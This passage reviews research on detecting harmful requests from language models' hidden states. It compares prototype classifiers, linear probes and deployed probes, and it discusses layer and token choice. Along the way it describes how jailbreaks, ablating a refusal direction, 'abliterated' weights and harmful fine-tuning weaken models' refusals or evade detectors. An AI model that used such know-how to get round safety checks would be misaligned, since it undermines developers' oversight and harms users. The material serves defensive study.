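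Ng and Jordan showed that, with unlimited examples, logistic regression has an error at least as low as that of naive Bayes. But naive Bayes can get close to its own limiting error with far fewer examples. The number it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of features. With 4,096 features, that is about 8 examples versus 4,096, ignoring constant factors. In their experiments, naive Bayes was often more accurate at first, and logistic regression overtook it as the training set grew.

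These results assume conditions that moderation only partly meets. The logarithmic rate requires, roughly, that many features each carry some evidence about the class. The rate applies to a classifier that estimates one variance per feature, while MLPM estimates a full covariance matrix. The theory also assumes that the test data come from the same source as the training data, which is rarely true for a deployed moderator.

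### MLPM's prototypes against other classifiers

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared GDA prototypes with four other classifiers on the last layer, using all of WildGuardMix's training data. Logistic regression is the only other linear method. The MLP is a small neural network, a random forest averages many decision trees, and XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The table gives the average F1 over the eight test sets.

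| Model | GDA prototypes | Logistic regression | XGBoost | MLP | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 86.25 | 84.51 | 86.02 | 85.44 | 84.31 |
| Mistral | 84.18 | 84.32 | 82.15 | 83.93 | 82.09 |
| OLMo2 | 89.44 | 86.82 | 89.37 | 87.24 | 87.63 |
| Qwen3 | 85.36 | 84.36 | 84.47 | 84.02 | 82.69 |

Prototypes beat logistic regression with three of the four models, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, and trail it by 0.1 with Mistral. XGBoost comes within 0.3 points of the prototypes with Llama and OLMo2 but falls 2 points behind with Mistral. None of the three nonlinear classifiers beats the prototypes with any model, so a curved boundary brings no benefit. These margins are much smaller than the 6 to 10 points between Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance, so a developer who uses plain class means has more to gain from adding the covariance than from switching to another type of classifier.

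The prototypes' lead over logistic regression comes from test sets that differ from the training data. It therefore need not contradict Ng and Jordan, even though this comparison has the most training data. On WildGuardMix's own test set, logistic regression is slightly ahead with three of the four models. On the OpenAI moderation set, prototypes lead by 4 to 6 points with every model.

The alarm threshold may explain part of this pattern. Logistic regression does relatively well on WildJailbreak, where nine in ten requests are harmful, and relatively badly on the OpenAI set, where most are benign. A probe would produce the same result just by flagging more requests. But the threshold cannot explain the whole pattern, because the prototypes also catch more of HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful.

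In its comparison with earlier detectors, the preprint names two baselines after Ayub and Majumdar (2024) and Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), but it uses the names inconsistently. One set of detailed results lists the logistic regression scores under Abdelnabi and the XGBoost scores under Ayub and Majumdar, while another set reverses the names. It is safer to identify these baselines by classifier type.

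Matching the scores in this way also makes it possible to compare MLPM with logistic regression at different training sizes. Averaged over the four models, MLPM's lead grows with training size, from 0.7 points with 100 examples to 1.6 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 10,000. With 100 examples and Qwen3, logistic regression is ahead by 1.2 points. Ng and Jordan's result would suggest the opposite trend, with a generative method having its largest advantage when examples are scarce. MLPM may do less well with 100 examples because a full covariance is hard to estimate from so few. The test does not isolate the method of fitting, because MLPM also uses several layers and has to learn their weights, while the logistic regression uses one.

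MLPM's score of 82.7%, with the Llama model and 100 training examples, is probably for the WildGuardMix test set alone, although the caption describes the training-size scores as averages over all the harmfulness datasets. The baselines' scores with full training data match their WildGuardMix scores to two decimal places, and the main text also describes a test on WildGuardMix.

### When similar AUROCs hide a practical gap

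*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) provides a cleaner test of fitting methods with few examples. It covers 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). Each family includes a base model, a version tuned to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version, whose weights were edited to remove a direction in the hidden states that leads the model to refuse.

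For each model, he fitted directions on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 benign ones from Alpaca. He used another 50 of each to choose the layer. The test set had 670 harmful requests (370 from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench) and 750 benign ones (500 from Alpaca and 250 from XSTest).

AdvBench requests all end in a full stop and Alpaca requests usually don't. A classifier that used only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99 on the unedited data, so Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation from every request. He represented each request by the highest value of each hidden-state entry across the request's tokens (max-pooling), whereas MLPM uses the last token.

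His simplest direction is the difference of means, which gives the same ranking as two prototypes with Euclidean distance. He also optimised a direction by starting from the difference of means and adjusting it to increase

$$\hat U(w)=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i,j}\sigma\!\left(w^{\top}(x_i-x_j)\right),$$

where $x_i$ is a harmful example, $x_j$ a benign one, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of each. A term is close to 1 when the harmful example scores well above the benign one, so the sum is a smooth version of AUROC. This is discriminative fitting, although the loss differs from that of logistic regression. A third method scored requests by their angle from a fitted direction. The table compares these methods, averaged over the 12 models, with four existing safety classifiers on the same test set.

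| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Angle from a fitted direction | 0.962 | 0.607 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.994 | 0.932 |
| Latent Guard, a probe on hidden states | 0.959 | 0.576 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.939 | 0.304 |

(The preprint's list of contributions credits 0.982 to the difference of means, but the results section and the per-model scores assign it to the optimised direction.)

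The difference of means and the optimised direction differ by only 0.007 in AUROC, but at a 1% false positive rate, the difference of means misses 29% of harmful requests and the optimised direction misses 20%. For a service that receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, the optimised direction would catch about 90 more of them.

AUROC barely reflects this gap because false positive rates below 1% cover only one hundredth of the curve's horizontal axis, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. In principle, a detector could catch nothing at a 1% false positive rate and still have an AUROC of 0.99 if a few benign requests scored above every harmful one and it ranked the rest correctly.

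The figures at a 1% false-positive rate are also less certain, because the seven or eight highest-scoring of the 750 benign test requests determine the threshold. For the Qwen2.5 base model, the difference of means catches 66% of harmful requests, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 76%. The benefit of optimisation also varies by model. It raises the catch rate from 65% to 83% for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model but leaves it at 86% for the instruction-tuned Llama.

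Llorente-Saguer's sample-size results fit Ng and Jordan's result better than MLPM's do. He repeated the fitting with 10 to 100 examples per class. The difference of means stopped improving at about 50, while the optimised direction was still improving at 100. The difference of means needs no covariance estimate, which brings this comparison closer to the one Ng and Jordan analysed. But he did not test a version with Mahalanobis distance, so it is unclear how much a covariance estimate would close the gap between the two methods.

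### What a successful probe shows about the model

If a probe labels new requests correctly, the hidden states contain information that separates the two classes, and a weighted sum can extract it. Researchers call such information linearly decodable. The information may be about something other than harm, such as the full stops in AdvBench. Decodability also does not show that the model uses the information to produce its response.

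The abliterated models no longer have the refusal direction, but the optimised direction's AUROC on them differs by at most 0.007 from its value on the matching instruction-tuned models. The signal that the probe detects therefore remains after the refusal direction is removed.

The direction a probe finds also depends on how the researcher reduces the tokens' hidden states to one vector. Llorente-Saguer compared max-pooling with using the last token at the same layer and found almost perpendicular directions, both of which separated the classes well. He concludes that a probe finds a direction suited to the method used, and that this direction need not be the feature the model uses.

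He also tested how concentrated the signal is by removing the difference-of-means direction from the hidden states and fitting a new direction. On the four instruction-tuned models, the average AUROC fell to 0.60 with max-pooling. He takes this as evidence that the signal lies mostly along one direction, but the test would give a similar result even if the signal were spread across many directions. Removing the difference of means gives both classes the same mean in the fitting data, which leaves little for any linear method to detect.

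To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe how the model's answers change; a classifier's accuracy is not enough. Arditi and colleagues (2024) calculated a difference of means, as is done for Euclidean prototypes, at the last token of requests in chat format. When they removed this direction from the hidden states, models stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

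With Mahalanobis distance, the weights are even harder to read as a description of the model. Multiplying by the inverse covariance changes the direction of the weight vector, so it no longer matches the difference of means. In the six-example case, for instance, an entry that was higher in harmful requests received no weight. The weights specify how to combine the entries into a score, while the difference of means describes how harmful and benign requests differ on average.

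A detector can work well even if it reads a different feature from the one the model uses. But it may be less robust, because rewording a request could lower the detector's score without making the model any less likely to comply.

### Probes in deployed systems

By January 2026, two large developers had published work on probes for their own products. Both used weights learned by training rather than calculated from class means. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, which is a separate language model, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long shadow deployment on real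 traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, including both correct and false alarms. In separate tests on recorded jailbreaks, the errors of the probe and the external classifier overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, which helps explain why the combination worked better than either alone.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings had informed the deployment of misuse probes in Gemini products. They tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average. A nonlinear probe that scored short windows of tokens and kept the highest result missed 3%. On ordinary short attacks, the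 linear probe missed 14% and the nonlinear probe missed 9%.

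## How the choice of layer and token changes the prototypes

A request has one hidden state for each combination of token and layer, so the 20-token request described earlier has 640 in the Llama model. A developer has to choose which to use before averaging them into prototypes. This choice affects where the prototypes lie and how well they separate the classes. It can also affect what they represent, because some hidden states reflect whether a request is harmful and others reflect whether the model is about to refuse it.

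### Each layer has its own prototypes

Prototypes from one layer can't classify hidden states from another. Each layer changes the vectors it receives, so the same request lies at a different point after layer 10 than after layer 20. MLPM therefore gives each layer $l$ its own pair of means, $\mu_+^{l}$ and $\mu_-^{l}$, and its own covariance $\Sigma^{l}$, which both classes share.

The straight-line gap between the two means doesn't show how well a layer separates the classes, because the size and spread of hidden states differ between layers. The Mahalanobis distance between the prototypes corrects for this:

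$$D_l=\sqrt{(\mu_+^{l}-\mu_-^{l})^{\top}\,(\Sigma^{l})^{-1}\,(\mu_+^{l}-\mu_-^{l})}.$$

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the classifier's AUROC at that layer is $\Phi(D_l/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. The table shows three invented layers in which each hidden state is a single number.

| Layer | Gap between means | Standard deviation | $D_l$ | AUROC |
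|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 2 | 0.92 |

Layer 30 has the widest gap, but layer 20 separates the classes better.

### Separation from early to late layers

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, followed the last token's hidden state through every layer of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer they estimated a harm direction by linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage, using a formula to calculate the amount of shrinkage from the data. This gives the same weights as Mahalanobis prototypes, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, scaled to length 1. A request's projection at a layer is the cosine of the angle between its hidden state and that layer's harm direction. Their detector, HERALD, classifies requests by how the projection changes from layer to layer.

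In Llama-3.1-8B, the projections are near zero up to about layer 8. They then rise steadily for harmful requests, to about 0.4 or more in the last layers, but stay flat or oscillate for benign requests. The projection of a typical jailbreak rises in 83% of the steps from one layer to the next, compared with 49% for benign requests, which is about the rate expected by chance.

Part of this pattern follows from how the direction is calculated. On the examples used for fitting, the harmful mean always projects further along the direction than the benign mean, even if the labels are random. The steady growth is not guaranteed, but it still needs confirmation on other data. Mohammad and Bayazıt checked it by averaging the projections of 500 prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset they also used to fit the directions, and they do not say whether they held these prompts out. They also found that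 directions fitted on different random 80% samples of the training data had cosine similarities above 0.97. But two such samples share about 80% of their examples, so their directions would be similar anyway.

The benchmark results are better evidence, because most of the test sets come from other sources. With Llama, a detector limited to the first ten layers had an average F1 of 80.4%, compared with 84.2% for the middle third and 84.9% for the last third. (The paper describes these as WildGuardMix scores, but the matching figures for the full detector are its averages over eight test sets.) Random directions scored 77.2% in the same setup, only about three points below the early layers.

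Mohammad and Bayazıt recorded the first layer at which each request's projection passed a high threshold. In Llama, jailbreaks passed it earlier, at layer 7.4 on average, compared with layer 14.2 for direct harmful requests. These figures for individual harm categories fit poorly with their suggestion that the projection rises because the model works out a request's intent gradually, especially when a jailbreak conceals it. Jailbreaks often have a recognisable style, such as role-play, and early layers may be picking up that style before the model has processed what the user is asking for.

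The layers that separate the classes best may also differ from the layers where the model uses the information. Mohammad and Bayazıt took 200 jailbreak prompts that Llama would normally refuse and removed the harm direction from the hidden states at one layer. Removing it where the projection climbs fastest, usually between layers 14 and 18, cut the refusal rate from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing it at layer 30 cut the rate only to 88.0%. A late layer can therefore work well for detecting harmful requests even though changing the hidden states there has little effect on the response.

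Early layers look much more useful in Llorente-Saguer's results. In three of his four model families, the difference of means had an AUROC above 0.92 from the early layers onwards. He took the maximum over all tokens, so a telling word such as "malware" could affect the score even in an early layer, whereas the last token receives this information only through attention. His requests were also mostly short and direct, which makes them easier to classify. In the fourth family, Qwen2.5, deeper layers were not always better. The AUROC fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, and was 0.975 at layer 22 of the instruction-tuned model.

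### No layer is best everywhere

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested layers individually on several models and datasets and found that the best layer depended on both. When MLPM learned a weight for each layer, it gave more weight to the middle layers in Mistral and to the final layers in OLMo2. A low weight doesn't prove that a layer is poor, since the layer may only duplicate its neighbours. But Mohammad and Bayazıt's results show the same difference between the two models. The middle third of the layers scored 0.9 points higher than the last third in Mistral, and 0.9 points lower in OLMo2.

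The best layer also depends on how the developer extracts the hidden state. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer separately for each of four extraction methods, which combine two ways of reading the tokens with two input formats. The chat format wraps the request in the markers a chat model expects, and the raw format is the request alone. The table gives the chosen layer for each instruction-tuned model.

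| Model | Layers in model | Maximum, raw | Maximum, chat | Last token, raw | Last token, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 | 22 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | 19 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Some of these differences are probably noise. He chose each layer by its AUROC on 50 harmful and 50 benign requests, and when several layers separate such a small set almost perfectly, a few requests can change which layer scores highest. The choice among those layers also matters little. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's tests, the best single layer beat the last layer by only 0.6 to 0.8 points of average F1. But the Qwen2.5 results show that a bad choice can lower performance far more.

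### Choosing a layer without the test data

A developer who scores all 32 layers on the test set and reports the best one will overstate how well the detector works. Suppose every layer labels 85% of requests correctly in the long run and the test set has 500 requests. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and if the layers made independent errors, the best of the 32 would score about 88%. Real layers share many of their errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but the chosen layer would still label only 85% of new requests correctly.

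The solution is to compute the prototypes on one set of examples, pick the layer on a second (the validation set) and measure performance once on a third. Llorente-Saguer followed this procedure. Mohammad and Bayazıt also picked their best single layer on a validation set. Any developer with some spare labelled examples can make the same choice, although Mohammad and Bayazıt call it an "oracle" and argue that a developer would not have the information to make it at deployment. If examples are scarce, the developer can use cross-validation, which rotates the examples between fitting and validation and averages the scores.

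Choosing a layer also requires a suitable validation set. Llorente-Saguer's had only 50 benign requests, so a single false alarm gave a false positive rate of 2%. This made the set too small to choose a layer by its performance at a 1% false positive rate. It also came from the same two datasets as his fitting examples. Since the best layer varies between datasets, a layer chosen this way may suit only those two. Validating on a dataset or harm category that was not used to build the prototypes would better prepare the classifier for new kinds of harm.

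### The last token, the mean and the maximum

After choosing a layer, the developer has to reduce the hidden states of all the tokens to one vector. Suppose a request has three tokens with the hidden states (1, 5), (4, 2) and (2, 3). Using only the last token gives (2, 3), and averaging over the tokens gives about (2.3, 3.3). Taking the maximum of each entry gives (4, 5), which is not the hidden state of any of the tokens.

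These methods respond differently if a user adds harmless text after a harmful request. The mean moves towards the harmless text, which is why the averaging probe for Gemini missed attacks inside very long prompts. The maximum can't fall, because the earlier tokens keep their hidden states, but it can rise for reasons unrelated to harm, so long requests may cause more false alarms. The last token is now a different token, and its hidden state reflects the harmful part only as far as attention carries that information forward.

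Mohammad and Bayazıt compared three choices in their detector. The table gives the average F1.

| Model | First token | Mean over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 80.6 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| Mistral | 79.3 | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| OLMo2 | 82.4 | 87.2 | 89.3 |

The last token beats the mean by 2.1 to 2.6 points. The first token's scores are suspiciously high, because a token cannot draw on later ones and so the first token's hidden state contains at most the first word of the request. In chat format, it would be the same for every request. A score of about 80% on these test sets is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises harm, and the last token's two-point lead over the mean is a larger share of the real signal than it appears.

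With Llama, adding harmless text to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered F1 on WildGuardMix from 86.3% to 85.0% after 50 extra tokens and to 81.5% after 200. When the classifier used each request's highest projection across the layers, still at the last token, F1 fell only to 83.8%. This change lowered F1 by 0.4 points on requests without added text.

### The end of a reasoning chain

Reasoning models write a chain of intermediate text before they answer, so a developer could read the hidden state at the end of that chain, when the model has had more chances to work out what the request involves. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested this on several Qwen3 models. In models with more than 1.7 billion parameters, reading the state at the end of the chain instead of the end of the prompt raised F1 on WildGuardMix by at most 0.5 points. In smaller models, the end of the prompt worked better.

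For most uses, a half-point gain doesn't justify waiting for the model to write its whole chain of thought before the detector can act. Waiting gives up the main advantage of checking a request during prefill, and the chain may contain harmful material. Requests whose harm emerges only after long reasoning would be an exception, but an average over WildGuardMix provides little evidence about them.

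Using the hidden state at the end of the prompt works less well in some reasoning models. With a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason, MLPM had an average F1 of 85.2% on the harmfulness test sets, but it flagged 51% of the 2,744 harmless exam questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. With the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, it flagged none of them. Prototypes for a reasoning model therefore need their own false-alarm test on the kinds of questions its users ask.

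### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

"The last token of the prompt" can mean either the last token of the user's instruction or the final marker of the chat template. Chat software wraps each request in this template, whose markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. Both tokens can draw on the whole instruction, but *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that they hold different information.

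Removing the markers that follow the instruction made three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. This suggests that much of the decision to refuse forms only at these markers.

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so ordinary examples cannot show whether a hidden state reflects harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed one class centre from refused harmful requests and another from accepted harmless ones. They then tested which centre was closer to harmful requests that the model accepted and to harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about a "strangle", a type of options trade. At the last token of the instruction, these exceptions were on average closer to the centre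 that matched their harmfulness, whereas at the last token of the chat template they were closer to the centre that matched the model's response.

The datasets may have contributed to this result. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, which also supplied some of the examples for the harmless centre, so a shared writing style could have placed them closer to it. But style alone does not explain why the same kinds of exceptions are closer to one centre at one token and to the other centre at the other token.

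To test whether the models use this information, Zhao and colleagues computed a difference of means at each of the two tokens. They call the difference at the end of the instruction the harmfulness direction and the difference at the end of the template the refusal direction. Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction at layer 9 and 100% with the refusal direction at layer 11.

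Both directions cause refusals, so the researchers needed a task in which the two directions would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, where the correct reply is "No", adding the harmfulness direction made the model switch to "Certainly", as expected if the model now classifies the request as harmful. When they added the refusal direction instead, the model generally kept replying "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

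This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. The refusal direction pushes the model towards the word "No", which could hide a change in how it classifies a harmless request. The researchers also added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the extra question, but added the refusal direction throughout the input because it had little effect otherwise.

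The choice of token matters most to a moderator when a jailbreak succeeds. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Prototypes built from the hidden states of plain requests at the end of the template could miss such jailbreaks, because the hidden state there resembles that of a request the model will answer. Persuasive jailbreaks, which surround a request with a plausible justification, sometimes weakened the harmfulness signal as well, so using the end of the instruction instead only partly solves the problem.

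On ordinary requests, the end of the template works very well. Llorente-Saguer tested optimised directions on four instruction-tuned models and found these average results:

| Hidden state used | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, raw request | 0.972 | 0.693 |
| Maximum over tokens, raw request | 0.984 | 0.813 |
| Last token, chat format | 0.993 | 0.908 |

His test set contained no disguised requests. The model refuses most plain requests that are harmful and answers most that are harmless, so a detector can do well on them by picking up either harmfulness or refusal. A developer who takes hidden states from the end of the template should test the detector on jailbreaks that the model answers.

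### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It is the probe that caught 58% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate in Llorente-Saguer's comparison of safety classifiers. At each layer it measures how similar the last instruction token's hidden state is to the harmful and harmless class centres, and then averages the difference over all $L$ layers:

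$$\Delta(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^{l},\mu_+^{l})-\cos(h^{l},\mu_-^{l})\right].$$

It flags the request if the result is positive. Latent Guard is therefore a prototype classifier with cosine distance, equal weight for every layer and no covariance. The researchers computed the centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. At a single layer, the difference between the cosines is

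$$\frac{1}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(\frac{\mu_+}{\lVert\mu_+\rVert}-\frac{\mu_-}{\lVert\mu_-\rVert}\right)^{\top}h,$$

so its sign is that of a linear probe with a bias of zero. The boundary always passes through the origin, wherever the two classes happen to lie.

The table compares its accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3. In each cell, Latent Guard's accuracy comes first.

| Test requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
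|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with an optimised suffix | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Persuasive jailbreaks | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreaks with a fixed template | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful requests that the model accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

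Latent Guard had an advantage in the last two rows because the datasets behind those tests also contributed other examples to its centres. On ToxicChat, which contributed none, it did worse than Llama Guard 3. The Qwen2 version caught 34% of unsafe requests and passed 80% of safe ones, compared with 47% and 93% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version caught 73% of unsafe requests but also flagged 65% of safe ones. The fixed threshold of zero is probably part of the problem, and an operator could adjust it on a sample of real traffic. But a new threshold would not help the Llama 2 version much, because it flagged safe and unsafe requests at nearly the same rate.

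The harmfulness signal may also persist after fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models then began to accept new harmful requests, but Latent Guard's scores for those requests hardly changed. This would be useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, though the researchers tested only one narrow kind of fine-tuning.

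### Two directions 73 degrees apart

Llorente-Saguer fitted two directions at the same layer to requests in chat format, one using the last token of the template and the other using the maximum over tokens. Across four small instruction-tuned models, the angle between the two directions averaged 73 degrees and ranged from 63 to 78. They may differ this much because different tokens hold different information. Most of the angle comes from how he reduced the tokens to one vector, but some may come from the fitting method, because he used a plain difference of means for the first direction and optimised the second. In his other tests, those two fitting methods gave directions about 9 degrees apart on average.

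Each direction separated the classes almost perfectly on the kind of hidden state it came from, with AUROCs between 0.98 and 1.00. Each also worked on the other kind, with AUROCs from 0.91 to just under 1.00. This is possible because a direction that captures only part of the gap between the classes can still rank nearly every pair of requests correctly if the gap is large relative to the classes' spread.

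Suppose hidden states have two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 2 within a class. The benign mean is (0, 0) for both methods, while the harmful mean is (20, 3) when the developer reads the last token and (3, 20) when the developer takes the maximum over tokens. The directions from the benign mean to the two harmful means are 73 degrees apart. When a method's hidden states are projected onto its own direction, the class means are 20.2 apart, or about ten standard deviations. On the other method's direction, they are still 5.9 apart (20.2 × cos 73°), or about three standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.98.

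The real directions are also more similar than two random directions would be. They are 73 degrees apart, which is a cosine of 0.29, whereas two random directions in models of this size typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two methods capture different aspects of one feature inside the model or two separate features.

Prototypes built with one method may not work with the other, even if the AUROC is high. In the example, the last-token prototypes place the boundary halfway between the classes, at a score of 10.1. If a developer applies them to maximum-based hidden states, the scores still rank harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, but harmful requests score only 5.9 on average, so the detector misses 98% of them.

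A prototype is therefore specific to the layer, input format and tokens used to compute it, and to the exact point within the layer. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take the output of each layer's feed-forward step, while Llorente-Saguer takes the output of the whole layer. The version of the model matters too. When Llorente-Saguer applied directions from base models to their instruction-tuned versions, AUROC fell by at most 0.01 in three families. In Gemma-3, however, instruction tuning had rotated the direction by 73 degrees. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.92 on the tuned model, but it caught only 18% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 75% for a direction fitted to the tuned model.

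## Combining prototypes from several layers

Because the best layer differs between models and datasets, MLPM builds prototypes at every layer and learns how much weight each deserves.

### The MLPM algorithm

Chrabąszcz and colleagues build the detector in five steps:

1. Run each labelled example through the model once and save the last token's vector from the feed-forward step of every layer. The Llama model gives 32 vectors per example.
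2. At each layer, compute the harmful mean, the benign mean and the inverse of the shared covariance.
3. At each layer, use GDA to turn every example's two distances into a probability that the example is harmful. Each example now has 32 probabilities.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from those 32 probabilities, with a penalty that sets many of the layer weights to zero.
5. Discard the layers with zero weight.

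When a new request arrives, the detector computes a probability $P^l(x)$ at each remaining layer and combines them:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_l w^l\,P^l(x)\Big).$$

Here $w^l$ is the weight of layer $l$, $b$ is the intercept and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose three layers remain, with weights 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, and the intercept is −2.5. Two requests then score as follows:

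| Request | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 | Weighted sum plus intercept | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.65 | 0.34 |

Layer 10 disagrees with the other two layers on both requests, and they outweigh it both times.

The preprint's formula for this step has no intercept. Without one, a request with a harm probability of zero at every layer would have a sum of zero and a combined probability of 0.5, whatever the weights. With positive weights, no request could score below 0.5, and request B would score 0.86. MLPM passes about 99% of ordinary harmless requests, so the working detector must have an intercept or an alarm threshold above 0.5, which has the same effect.

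Because MLPM adds probabilities, no layer can contribute more than its weight. In the example above, layer 10 can add at most 1.5. If MLPM added log-odds instead, one extreme value could override every other layer. The earlier request at (20, −25), for example, had log-odds of 102 under GDA, although it resembled none of its examples.

The drawback is that MLPM loses most of the difference between a confident prediction and a very confident one. If a layer's prototypes are a Mahalanobis distance of 3 apart and the Gaussian assumption holds, about 70% of harmful requests get a probability above 0.95 at that layer. The combination then works much like a weighted vote. With the weights above, any two layers that give a probability of harm near 1 are enough to raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5.

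### How the penalty removes layers

The logistic regression minimises its usual loss plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights multiplied by a constant $\lambda$:

$$-\sum_i\Big[y_i\log q_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\Big]+\lambda\sum_l |w^l|.$$

Here $q_i$ is the combined probability for example $i$, and $y_i$ is its label. An L1 penalty removes layers by setting their weights to exactly zero, while a squared penalty only shrinks their influence. For example, if raising one layer's weight from 0 to 0.1 would lower the loss by 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 5, the L1 penalty would rise by 0.5, more than the loss falls, so the weight stays at zero. A squared penalty would rise by only 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, so the layer would keep a small weight.

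The L1 penalty is particularly effective at removing redundant layers. If two neighbouring layers give almost the same probabilities, a weight of 2 on one of them incurs the same penalty as a weight of 1 on each, and the regression tends to keep whichever layer fits the examples slightly better. A different sample of examples could reverse the choice, so the weights are not reliable evidence of where the model represents harm.

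### Why layers have to make different mistakes

A layer's score depends partly on whether the request is harmful and partly on irrelevant properties, such as its length or style. Call the second part the layer's error. Averaging several layers reduces the error to the extent that the layers err in different directions. If $L$ layers have errors with the same variance $v$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of the average is

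$$\frac{1}{L^2}\Big[L\,v+L(L-1)\,r\,v\Big]=v\left[r+\frac{1-r}{L}\right].$$

The table shows how much of a single layer's error variance remains.

| Correlation between layers | 2 layers | 5 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 96% | 95% |

Correlations between layers should be high, because all layers process the same request and each builds on the output of the layers before it. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging five layers leaves 84% of the variance of a single layer, and adding another 27 lowers this by only three percentage points. A few widely spaced layers can therefore do almost as well as all of them.

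Even a modest reduction in noise can matter at a strict alarm threshold. Suppose each layer separates the class means by three standard deviations. A single layer then catches 75% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. Averaging the scores of five layers, with a correlation of 0.8 between layers, increases the separation to 3.27 standard deviations and the catch rate to 83%, although AUROC rises only from 0.983 to 0.990.

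Learned weights can do better than a plain average because they can be negative. Suppose two layers separate the classes by the same amount, but the second layer's errors have a standard deviation 1.5 times as large, and the two layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are then about 1.64 and −0.64. Subtracting the second layer cancels part of the error that both share, which reduces the error variance to 78% of the first layer's. A negative weight therefore doesn't mean that a layer's prototypes classify harmful requests as benign.

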